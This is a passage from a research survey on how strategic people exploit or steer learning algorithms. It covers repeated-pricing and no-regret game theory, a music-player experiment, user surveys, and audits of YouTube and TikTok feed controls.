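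Campaigns may also meet opposition. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulates two groups acting on the same recommender, each trying to promote or demote particular items for all users. It draws each group mainly from one cluster of people with similar tastes and measures success by how many users see the target items among their top recommendations. Members of real fandoms probably also have similar tastes, which makes them easy to organise. In the low-rank model, though, helpers who all share one favourite incur the largest overlap penalty.

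## Exploiting a learner whose rule is known: repeated pricing and repeated games

The film viewer who ignores comedies brings the platform more clicks, and fans who promote a niche book can make the platform's recommendations more accurate. But when a shopper hides how much they would pay, the seller loses whatever the shopper saves. Researchers have studied this conflict for longer than they have studied feeds, and have fairly precise results on how much a strategic person can take from a learner.

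### Refusing a price worth paying

A seller offers the same buyer one item in each of two periods. The first price is 0.6. If the buyer accepts, the seller charges 0.6 again, and if the buyer refuses, the seller cuts the price to 0.3. The buyer values each item at 0.8 and discounts the second period by a factor γ. Accepting both offers gives the buyer 0.2 + 0.2γ, while refusing the first and accepting the second gives 0.5γ. Refusing is better when γ exceeds 2/3, and the seller then collects 0.3 instead of 1.2.

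A strategic buyer refuses the first offer if their value is below 0.6 + 0.3γ. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller's expected revenue is 0.57 from a naive buyer and 0.57 − 0.27γ from a strategic one. Charging 0.5 both times would bring in an expected 0.5 from either. Against strategic buyers, adjusting the price after the first offer therefore earns more than the fixed price only if γ is below about 0.26.

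Most feeds have no prices, but a video app that tests how many adverts a user will tolerate has much the same problem. A user who would sit through four adverts but always leaves at the second may get fewer next time.

### What a seller can guarantee

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) extend the problem to many rounds in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*. Their motivating case is online advertising, where an advertiser may buy thousands of ad spaces a day and is sometimes the only bidder.

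An ordinary no-regret algorithm is little help to this seller. If the advertiser refuses every price above 0.01, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.01. An algorithm that settles on 0.01 has no regret, even if each space was worth 0.80 to the advertiser. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the revenue that the best fixed price would have earned from a naive buyer, minus what the seller earns from a strategic buyer who knows the algorithm.

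In this model, buyers discount later rounds and sellers do not. This assumption suits advertising, where space bought long after a film's release is almost worthless to the film's distributor. The buyer's effective horizon, T_γ, is the sum of the discount weights over all T rounds.

Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm, for a buyer whose value never changes, starts at a price of 1 and multiplies it by a factor β after every refusal. The buyer refuses until the price falls to v(1 − γ)/(1 − γβ), where v is their value, and accepts from then on. The table applies this to a buyer with a value of 0.8 over 10,000 rounds, with β = 100/101, the setting they recommend for that many rounds. The seller could earn at most 8,000.

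| Buyer's discount factor | Effective horizon | Price at which the buyer starts to accept | Seller's loss, out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.73 | 750 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.40 | 4,030 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 7,290 |

Amin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order T_γ√T. The bound is informative only if the buyer's horizon, T_γ, is much shorter than √T, which is 100 here.

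A second algorithm handles buyers whose value varies from round to round. It alternates between trying every price and charging the one that earned most. The trial periods are longer than accurate estimates require, so that a buyer who wants to mislead the seller has to forgo more good purchases.

Amin and colleagues show that any pricing algorithm loses at least T_γ/12 to some buyer. Their proof reduces the repeated interaction to a single sale by picking one round at random, with probability proportional to the buyer's discount weights. Because the buyer already plays the repeated game optimally, they gain nothing by misstating their value in the single sale. But a seller who doesn't know that value cannot collect nearly all of it every time. Even the best random choice of price loses 1/e, or about 0.37, in the worst case, so the argument supports a larger constant than 1/12.

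If the buyer does not discount, T_γ equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The seller can still learn what the buyer would pay by drawing prices at random, regardless of past decisions, because the buyer then has no reason to lie and soon reveals their value. But once the seller uses this knowledge to set prices, the buyer has a reason to mislead.

This impossibility result depends on the conflict of interest, so it does not carry over to most recommendations. The film viewer also does not discount the future, but wants the platform to use what it learns. The result is more relevant to choices such as the number of adverts, where the platform benefits from what harms the user.

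### Later bounds

*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that a broad family of price-lowering algorithms, including the one in the table, cannot reduce the loss below order √T, and offers a better algorithm that deters buyers from refusing prices below their value. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) gives an algorithm that never lowers its price, so a refusal can at most stop the price from rising. For a fixed discount factor, its loss grows like log log T, which is about 2.2 for 10,000 rounds and 2.6 for a million.

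These algorithms offer one price at a time. In Zuo's (2026) *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, the seller can offer two options in each round. For instance, once the seller knows that a buyer's value is between 0.375 and 1, it offers either the item for 0.57 or, for 0.14, a 37.5% chance of getting it. Buyers whose value is above the midpoint of that range prefer the first option. A buyer with a value of 0.8 has an expected gain of 0.23 from the first option and 0.16 from the second.

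The seller offers the same menu throughout a phase and permanently stops selling if the buyer switches options. To mislead the seller, the buyer must therefore take the worse option for the whole phase, losing more than they could gain from better prices later.

Zuo compares this with earlier algorithms by Drutsa and by Haghtalab and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the value of each formula for 10,000 rounds and a horizon of 100, leaving out constants, so it shows only how the formulas scale.

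| Algorithm | Growth of the loss | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | T_γ√T | 10,000 |
| Drutsa | T_γ log T_γ log log T | 1,020 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | log T + T_γ log T_γ | 470 |
| Zuo | T_γ | 100 |

Zuo also proves that the lower bound of order T_γ applies to menus, so the result can be improved only by a constant factor. For a fixed discount factor, the loss no longer grows with the number of rounds.

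The method relies on the buyer's value never changing and on the seller's threat to stop selling. A video platform could hardly cut off a viewer for choosing inconsistently, since people's tastes vary with their mood.

Other recent work relaxes the assumption of a single buyer with a hidden value. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, study several returning buyers who submit bids, with prices that depend on the circumstances of each sale. Their guarantee holds in every equilibrium among the buyers, but allows a small loss per round that never disappears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers a pricing version of strategic classification. A seller who takes the data at face value in this setting has a loss proportional to the number of rounds, and more data does not fix this. In an example with five features, correcting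 for strategic behaviour reduces the loss to about 500 over 10,000 rounds.

### Sellers who cannot commit, and the ratchet effect

Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces an algorithm and sticks to it, but a shop can usually change its prices whenever it likes. In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) analyse a two-period sale without that commitment, where the seller sets whatever price is best for it at that point in each period.

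If buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every buyer is strategic, and nobody discounts the future, the seller opens at 0.3. Only buyers with values above 0.6 accept. In the second period, the seller charges them 0.6 and offers everyone else 0.3 again. A buyer with a value of 0.5 loses nothing by refusing at first, because they buy one item at 0.3 either way. If they accepted the first offer, the second price would be 0.6, which is more than the item is worth to them.

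| Buyers and pricing | Seller's revenue over two periods |
|---|---|
| All naive, prices adapt | 0.571 |
| Any mix, fixed price of 0.5 | 0.50 |
| All strategic, prices adapt | 0.45 |
| 63% strategic, prices adapt | 0.436 |

The seller's revenue is lowest when some buyers are strategic and others are naive, even though naive buyers are individually more profitable. A strategic buyer's refusal is more convincing in this mix because it might have come from a naive buyer who really does value the item at less than the price. The same should apply to a feed, where a strategic user's skip is credible because most skips are sincere.

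The number of rounds also matters. Earlier work predicts that if everyone is strategic and patient enough, and some buyers value the item at close to nothing, the seller will give the item away every day. Patel and colleagues find that this no longer holds when some buyers are naive. In a family of more plausible equilibria, the seller earns at least a fixed fraction of what it would earn with commitment, however few naive buyers there are. The fraction depends on how heavily both sides discount the future.

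Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. A regulator that raises a firm's target after a good year gives the firm a reason to hold back. A factory manager who could make 120 units may stop at 100, because making 120 would raise next year's requirement to 120. The cat lover faces a similar problem when one click leads to a feed full of cats, although in that case the platform is making a mistake rather than trying to get better terms.

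Amin and colleagues cite two economics works from the 2000s which found that a seller gains nothing by basing prices on past purchases if buyers look ahead and respond strategically. Both assumed that the seller already knew the distribution of buyers' values. Amin and colleagues' lower bound extends the conclusion to sellers who have to learn that distribution.

### Playing against a no-regret learner

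Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the setting from pricing to any repeated game with finitely many actions. A no-regret learner plays against a strategic player who tries to maximize total undiscounted payoff over T rounds.

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the amount the strategic player would get per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner respond as well as it can. Under mild assumptions, the strategic player can get almost this much from any no-regret learner by playing the committed strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response they want is strictly the learner's best. This works because a learner that kept choosing any other response would build up regret.

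The platform in Shirali's music example would therefore not need to know listeners' strategies in advance. If it used a no-regret algorithm, it would eventually respond to a listener's steady refusals almost as if the listener had announced them.

Against some learners, a strategic player can earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, shown here with one payoff set to 0.1. The strategic player chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the strategic player's payoff first and the learner's second.

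| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player wants the outcome Bottom and Right, which gives them a payoff of 2. But if they commit to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If they commit to playing it half the time or less, no column gives the strategic player more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

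Now suppose the learner always chooses the column with the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left. Over 1,000 rounds, the strategic player plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. Left builds up a total of 50 in the first half and loses it in the first 50 rounds of the second. Right, with a total of 0, then leads until the end, because Middle takes the whole second half to recover the 500 it lost in the first. The strategic player gets 2 in each of these roughly 450 rounds, or about 900 in all.

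The learner has no regret, because it earned about 0 and no single column would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. Its mistake shows only in the rounds where it chose Right. The strategic player played Bottom in all of those rounds, so Middle would have earned the learner about 450 more.

A learner has no swap regret if it avoids mistakes of this kind, meaning that in the rounds where it chose a given action, no other action would have done noticeably better on average. The strategic player can't get more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. When the learner chooses Right, for example, Right must be close to its best response to the strategic player's average behavior in those rounds. The strategic player could have committed to that average behavior instead, so by definition its payoff is no more than the Stackelberg value.

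The vulnerable learners are called mean-based, which means they rarely choose an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with better records. In the example, Middle's bad results in the first half keep its total payoff low even after it has become the best choice. A learner that gave more weight to recent rounds would have switched to Middle sooner, so this trick works best on a platform that weights old and new behaviour equally.

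With only two actions, any no-regret learner also has no swap regret. If a platform uses such a learner to choose between two kinds of content for each user, the user can therefore get the Stackelberg value but no more.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

A good plan for a larger game may be very hard to find, even though the two-phase plan above is easy to describe. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider a strategic player who knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. They show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. This holds for a wide range of mean-based learners, even if the strategic player can randomise. The proof builds games in which finding a good plan amounts to solving a hard problem about networks.

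These are worst cases in which the number of actions grows with the length of the game, so they don't rule out easy plans in ordinary situations. The film viewer, for example, does nearly as well as possible by ignoring every comedy. The result still makes it unlikely that users get everything they theoretically could from a complicated feed.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe earlier work on games in which a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to learn the best commitment against mean-based learners, but far fewer against learners with no swap regret. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so an experiment may reveal nothing until it outweighs everything that came before. Users of a feed face the same problem because they rarely know what the platform is maximising. Someone who skips cat videos for a day on a five-year-old account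 may see no change and wrongly conclude that skipping doesn't work.

When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the strategic player gains little by planning far ahead instead of just responding to what the learner is about to do in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use penalty kicks as an example. A goalkeeper leans towards the side that would have been better to cover in the past, and a kicker who knows this can benefit by alternating sides. Under suitable conditions, even if the goalkeeper's records contain random errors, the kicker's extra gain over T kicks grows like √T, so the extra gain per kick shrinks towards zero.

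### Pretending to be another type

When a learner sorts people into types, they can deceive it by imitating another type. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a leader learns the follower's type from the follower's responses and then uses the strategy meant for that type. A follower can get the treatment meant for another type by responding as that type would, which the paper calls the simplest and most natural form of deception. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) lets the follower respond as if they had any payoffs they like, whether or not a real type has them. It concludes that the follower can always compute a nearly optimal set of false payoffs.

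Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, argue that such results make deception look too easy, because in them the leader accepts the false type at once and the follower can then act on their real preferences. In their model, a regulator pays people to choose greener options, and pays more to those who need more persuading. A keen cyclist therefore has a reason to look like a driver. But the regulator learns only from actual trips, so the cyclist has to leave the bicycle at home to look like a driver, and receives no payment on those days.

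Araldo and colleagues split the effect of pretending into a gain, from being offered larger payments, and a cost, from making trips the person doesn't like. In round t, the gain is at most

R · √((t − 1) · D/2),

where R is the difference in expected payoff between the highest and lowest payments on offer. D is the largest KL divergence, over the possible payments, between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones they imitate. Pretending cannot pay in any round where this limit is below the cost.

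A simulation then used data on real journeys in London to define three types of traveller, who favoured cycling, public transport and driving. The payments offered to them for cycling were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. Cyclists who pretended to be another type lost more than they gained when the regulator learned from their trips, but gained overall when it believed whatever type they reported.

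Araldo and colleagues add that users have less to gain from manipulation when types are harder to tell apart. The limit on the gain is lower, but users also give up fewer preferred trips when they imitate a similar type. For example, someone who would cycle on 70% of trips might imitate a person who cycles on 30%, which makes D 0.34. If they imitate a person who cycles on 60% instead, D is only 0.02 and the limit falls to about a quarter, assuming that R stays the same. Their loss from imitation also falls to a quarter, because they give up one preferred trip in ten instead of four. The guarantee therefore covers about the same number of rounds in both cases.

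The guarantee also doesn't last long. If the cost were as large as R, the guarantee would cover only the first six rounds in this example. The London simulation suggests that pretending can remain unprofitable for longer, but payments were at most £0.90, so there was little to gain.

The model also requires the cyclist to keep pretending permanently. A more cunning cyclist could drive until the regulator was convinced, then cycle and collect the payments until it noticed. Araldo and colleagues exclude such plans, arguing that people can't manage complicated calculations, but this plan is simple.

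The distinction between reports and real choices applies well to recommendation. Likes and presses of "not interested" are close to reports, while viewing time is a real choice. Users therefore have to give up more to mislead a platform that relies on viewing time than one that relies on likes, but they also have to give up more to correct it when it has misread their tastes.

### Who leads when both sides adapt

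The seller in Amin and colleagues' model is the leader because it announces its algorithm before the buyer acts. In Deng and colleagues' games, the learner's rule is also fixed, yet the strategic player gets at least what a leader would. These descriptions are compatible because the learner chooses its rule first, but the rule then makes it follow whatever the other player does.

The player who leads, by committing to a strategy first, can gain a great deal. If a seller knows that an item is worth 0.8 to a buyer and can commit to a price, it charges 0.8 and the buyer gains nothing. If the buyer can instead commit to refusing any price above 0.01, the seller's best response is to charge 0.01.

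When neither side formally commits, the side that adapts more slowly ends up leading, as in the spam filter example. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it changes its rule slowly enough for people to respond to each version, and reactive if it adjusts quickly to what people do. They show that, under natural assumptions, simple learning rules produce the outcome in which the decision-maker leads if it is proactive, and the one in which the people lead if it is reactive.

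A recommendation platform can be both leader and follower. It may update its estimate of a user's tastes within minutes but change how it ranks videos only every few months. A user who skips cat videos for a week is then leading, because the platform updates its estimate in response, but is also following, because the user is responding to a ranking rule the platform has already set.

Zrnic and colleagues also find that both sides can be better off when the people lead. Unlike in a dispute over a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss, both can gain in a feed because a user who steers it towards videos they prefer may also watch more of them.

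## Evidence that users do this, and how far it moves their feeds

In the models so far, users think about what a platform will do with their clicks. It is hard to check whether people do this on a real platform, where a like could be sincere or strategic, and where people may react to a new algorithm only because they hear different music. Cen and colleagues avoided both problems by building a music player on which they could change what people believed about the algorithm without changing the music.

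### The music-player experiment

They recruited 750 people online and excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was far outside the normal range. Of the 657 who remained, about 70% used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The player picked songs at random from 196 popular tracks in 16 genres, regardless of what the participant did. Apart from chance, any difference between groups therefore came from what the researchers had told them.

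The experiment had a 3-by-2 design, combining three descriptions of the algorithm with two descriptions of the study:

1. At the start, half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like.
2. For the first session, everyone received the same instruction, which was to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify or Pandora.
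3. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would pay more attention to listening time. The rest received the first session's instruction again.

A naive user would ignore both descriptions, while a strategic user might respond to either.

Participants liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average if they had read that likes counted more, and 6.4 if they had read that listening time counted more. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. The table shows the effects on all five outcomes that Cen and colleagues registered in advance. The percentages are correct only if the researchers used natural logarithms.

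| Outcome | Told that likes count more, compared with no new information | Told that listening time counts more, compared with no new information | Promised recommendations, compared with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | not significant | not significant | +3.0 |
| Clicks on other controls | not significant | not significant | +6.9 |
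| Average listening time per song | not significant | not significant | about 18% shorter |
| Variation in listening time | about 18% lower (p = 0.06) | about 22% higher (p = 0.06) | about 26% lower |

The description of the algorithm changed how people used the like and dislike buttons but had no clear effect on anything else. Variation in listening time shifted in the direction Cen and colleagues expected, since people who think listening time counts should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner. But neither shift in listening time was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

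People may have steered mainly with the buttons because pressing "like", unlike cutting a good song short, costs them no enjoyment.

The promise of recommendations did make people skip sooner and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as giving up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback. It is the experiment's best evidence that people will make such a sacrifice to steer their recommendations, although five minutes of random songs is not much to give up. Skipping also brings more songs, and so more chances to press like or dislike. The researchers repeated the analysis with likes and dislikes as a share of the songs played, and report that their interpretation still holds.

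### Steering, or doing as asked?

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and then do it, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Telling participants that likes count more is close to asking them for likes.

Cen and colleagues respond that some behaviour changed without any prompting. The group told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the group given no new information, although its instructions did not mention the buttons. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers would have changed how long they listened, but average listening time hardly changed. This is a good argument. They also say that the group told about likes significantly changed its variation in listening time, but their p-value of 0.06 does not support that.

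They also argue that experimenter demand can't explain the effect of promising participants recommendations, because each participant saw only one description of the study and it did not name any behaviour. This is less convincing, since someone who reads that an algorithm will try to learn their tastes can easily conclude that the researchers want plenty of ratings.

Cen and colleagues' remaining argument is that the promise affected younger and older participants differently, a pattern they think demand effects would not produce. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more among older participants, whose likes and clicks increased more. Only the difference in fast skips was statistically significant. People of different ages may also have different ideas of how to be helpful, so demand effects could vary by age too. The original plan was to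 compare participants under 25 with the rest, but only 72 participants were under 25.

A null result raises more doubt about whether participants were planning ahead. By Cen and colleagues' definition, strategic users care how the algorithm works only because it affects their later recommendations, so participants who expected no recommendations should have ignored the description of the algorithm. But the description's effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on participants who did expect recommendations. If the whole effect of the message about likes had come from participants who expected recommendations, the message would have added about 5.8 likes and dislikes among them and none among the others. Judging roughly from the published standard errors, that gap would be about four standard errors, so the experiment should have detected it.

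Cen and colleagues note that people who plan ahead on Spotify may do so out of habit in a study where they have nothing to gain. Others may have wanted to help the researchers learn what the public likes. Either way, people's reactions to the same songs depended on what they believed about the algorithm, so the exogeneity assumption fails. The experiment provides stronger evidence of this dependence than of deliberate planning.

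Some evidence does suggest that users plan. Promising recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent users presumably care more about getting good recommendations.

The experiment can't show whether steering improves recommendations, because the songs were random throughout. Cen and colleagues leave that question to later research. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

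### What users report

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) comes closest to a follow-up. It cites the experiment as its starting point and reports a survey of 591 people about their use of TikTok and Netflix. The next table compares their answers with those from a survey of 100 US TikTok users by Haupt and colleagues, an open question that Cen and colleagues asked after the experiment, and a survey of 100 US users in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata.

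| Survey | Platform | What respondents report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues | TikTok | Actively curating their feed | nearly 60% |
| Cen and colleagues | any | Steering, described in their own words | 47% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | any | Having engaged with an item so that it would appear in their recommendations | 68% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | any | Having avoided an item so that it would appear less | 62% |
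| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | TikTok | Using likes or similar buttons to get more or less of something | 53% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Netflix | The same | 54% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | TikTok | Scrolling faster past unwanted items, or changing how they treat other items | 51% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Netflix | The same | 31% |

These figures are closer than one would expect from the methods used. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the open answers in ten sessions, and the share it classed as definite steering had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. They also included examples in their question, such as liking a song just to get similar ones, and put it to people who had just spent ten minutes in an experiment on the subject. Fedorova and colleagues asked whether people had ever done these things, so someone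 who had done so once would count.

The figures for scrolling probably include users who aren't trying to shape their feeds, since anyone might scroll quickly past a video they dislike. The gap between TikTok and Netflix fits the idea that steering is more worthwhile when items are short and the platform responds within minutes, but it may also arise because the question suits an endless feed of videos better than a menu of films.

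Researchers can't avoid these problems by surveying simulated people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compares human participants with "digital twins", language models set up to answer as those participants would. The twins' answers implied that 96% of them scrolled strategically or changed other behaviour on TikTok, even though 51% reported never using it.

Haupt and colleagues' respondents describe hiding interests as well as exaggerating them. One would use a private mode for "stuff that I wouldn't want to clog my feed". This respondent makes clear that they like the material, which suggests that they are steering their feed and that their taste hasn't changed. Another has a strong interest in religion but prefers to pursue it somewhere less frivolous than TikTok. A third is interested in hiking but follows no hikers, so TikTok "doesn't know". Haupt and colleagues count this as hiding,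 although the respondent may never have looked for hiking videos.

Some people also try to influence what others see. Of the 100 people in Fedorova and colleagues' survey, 32 had done this, including 20 who had engaged with something for this purpose and 20 who had avoided engaging, with eight having done both. Most of those who engaged wanted to promote a source they liked or supported, and six mentioned charity, such as helping a stranger's fundraising video spread. Those who avoided engaging mostly wanted to limit the reach of content they considered harmful, or to stay away from politics.

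All of these respondents came from paid online panels, whose members probably know more about websites than most people. Platform records suggest that explicit steering is less common. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) studied 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The average user watched 7,417 videos during the collection period, but only about 29% of users gave negative feedback, such as pressing "Do not recommend" or "Report", on even one video. The others may have steered by skipping videos, but these records can't distinguish skips meant to steer the feed from skips out of ordinary dislike.

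### Users' theories of the algorithm

Researchers call users' ideas about how a feed works "folk theories". The most basic one, that a platform learns from what users do, is widespread and correct. In the survey of 591 people, 90% of TikTok users and 93% of Netflix users thought that the platform analysed their past interactions. Of Fedorova and colleagues' 100 respondents, 92 thought that their behaviour affected their own recommendations. Only 57 thought that it affected other people's, and 28 were unsure, although collaborative filtering uses each person's behaviour to make recommendations to others.

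More specific theories are harder for users to check. One of Haupt and colleagues' respondents clicks on a neglected topic, leaves, clicks again and then searches for it, adding "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to." Even comparing feeds with a second account that did everything else the same would not be enough to find out. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two automated accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. Feeds vary so much by chance that users will often see a change after trying something new, even if what they tried had no effect.

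Platforms give users little help in shaping their feeds. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports that an earlier examination of YouTube's controls found the messages shown after a click were often vague. It also describes interviews from a 2022 study by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The users interviewed had tried many ways to remove unwanted recommendations, generally found YouTube's own features ineffective, and thought that results took sustained effort.

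Some theories concern what happens to other people's posts. Users can't tell from their own feeds whether the algorithm suppresses marginalised authors, as the BookTok campaigners believed, or whether any suppression is deliberate.

In the music-player experiment, participants pressed more buttons when they expected recommendations, but they did not vary their listening time more. Cen and colleagues infer that people assume explicit feedback counts for more than listening time. That assumption may be right for some music services, but it is a poor guide to TikTok, which relies heavily on viewing time.

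### Testing YouTube's buttons

Researchers measure how a feed responds by running automated accounts that follow a fixed script. Liu and colleagues ran 139 of them on YouTube in August 2022. Each account first watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated a single tactic 40 times to try to remove the topic.

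Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 US adults about YouTube's buttons and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent YouTube's adult users. The next table compares the buttons' effects with people's beliefs about them. The usage figures cover people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come from those who had used it.

| Tactic | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage | Knew the button | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness, out of 5 |
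|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete videos from the watch history | −77% | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% | – | – | – |
| Only reload the homepage | +32% | – | – | – |

"Not interested" cut the unwanted topic from 28.5% of the homepage to 3.5% on average. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" worked significantly on all four topics. The estimates are rough because each combination of topic and tactic is based on five accounts with ten homepage recommendations each.

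Users were right that disliking a video does comparatively little, but they rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which did better in the test. Users may judge "Don't recommend channel" by whether the channels they reject come back, and in the test those channels almost never did. Nearly all the unwanted videos that remained were from other channels. "Not interested" also removed most videos from channels that the account had never rejected.

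The Mozilla study produced a different ranking. Its researchers gave volunteers a browser button marked "Stop Recommending", which secretly pressed one of YouTube's buttons at random. "Don't recommend channel" led to the recommendations that least resembled the rejected videos. The study was closer to real life than a scripted test because the volunteers used YouTube normally and chose which videos to reject. However, it could not follow a single topic from start to finish.

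No tactic significantly reduced the topic among the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video, even when it worked on the homepage. A user who has removed the topic from their homepage can therefore still see it after clicking on a video. This makes sense if the recommendations beside a video depend mainly on the video being watched.

### How strongly TikTok responds

Earlier audits of TikTok found that following a creator changed the feed most, and that watching and liking had weaker, roughly equal effects. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work in January and February 2025, watching had the strongest effect and following came next. Their accounts watched 250 videos on TikTok's website in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

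Small differences in viewing time had little effect on feeds. In one test, an account watched half of each video on its chosen topics and a quarter of every other video, and its feed hardly changed. Watching everything to the end and playing the chosen videos twice worked only slightly better. When an account played them four times, the share of matching videos rose clearly. If this is typical, stopping each cat video a little early probably does little to change a cat lover's feed.

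The results for likes are hard to interpret. Mosnar and colleagues report that liking videos on chosen topics at first reduced the share of such videos, then raised it sharply after about 1,000 videos. But they also say each account watched only 1,000 videos, which leaves little room for a later rise. When they requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The algorithm may therefore never have received many of the likes the audit was testing.

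In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) ran a program on TikTok's phone app that liked videos it classified as being about a chosen topic and skipped the rest. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos had received three times as many of them as an account that only scrolled, and one that liked sports videos had received twice as many. Each experiment used only one account, and identical accounts differ so much that the exact multiples mean little. The increase is still plausible, and it suggests that likes bring more videos on a topic when TikTok records them.

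The accounts then skipped 50 more videos without liking any, and their topics kept appearing at the same rate. Skipping was more effective in the cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues, where it roughly halved the topic's share over 200 videos. One difference is that Le and colleagues' accounts skipped everything. A platform can learn little about someone's view of pets from a skip if they skip all other videos too, so a user who wants less of one topic probably needs to keep watching videos on other topics.

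An account that liked sad videos on any subject received no more of them than the account that only scrolled. Accounts that combined sadness with a topic, such as cats or mental health, received 1.5 to 2 times as many matching videos as the account that only scrolled. The study's classifier labelled mood correctly only about 78% of the time, so it could have missed a small effect of liking by mood alone. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok prioritises topics over moods. If they are right, TikTok's user models lack a distinction that matters to users, and the respondent who likes animal videos and comedy when the feed gets too dark has found a sensible workaround, because TikTok can recognise those topics.

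Delay makes these effects harder for users to notice. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers had accounts watch 25 videos on cooking and 25 on a polarising topic, then waited a day before measuring so that TikTok could take the new interests into account. A user who judges their steering by the next few videos may give up before it takes effect.

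Audit results also go out of date. In a 2022 audit, two identical accounts had feeds that were 35% similar, compared with the 10% that Mosnar and colleagues found three years later. Mosnar and colleagues' conclusions changed with the measure they used. Feeds in different countries had almost nothing in common by a strict measure of hashtag similarity, but were about 65% similar by a looser one. Any ranking of likes, follows and viewing time is therefore best treated as a description of one version of the app.

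### From automated accounts to people

The audits probably show a larger effect than an ordinary user would get from the same tactic, because automated accounts apply it more consistently than people do. A person may forget to press the button or be tempted by the topic they are trying to avoid.

There is some evidence that real people's feeds respond too. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a temporary boost shifted the mix of categories in users' feeds, and users remained more engaged with the platform after the boost ended. They were not trying to steer their feeds, but the result suggests that a brief period of different behaviour can have effects that outlast it.

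None of these studies measured whether people preferred the feeds they ended up with. An automated account has no tastes, so an audit can show that a topic disappeared but not whether its replacement was better. Engagement doesn't reliably show preference either, for the reasons Kleinberg and colleagues give. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' survey, where people who had used "Not interested" rated it 3.4 out of 5. But they were rating how well it removed unwanted videos, and they couldn't know what YouTube would have shown them otherwise.

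## What strategic users do to a platform's payoff and data

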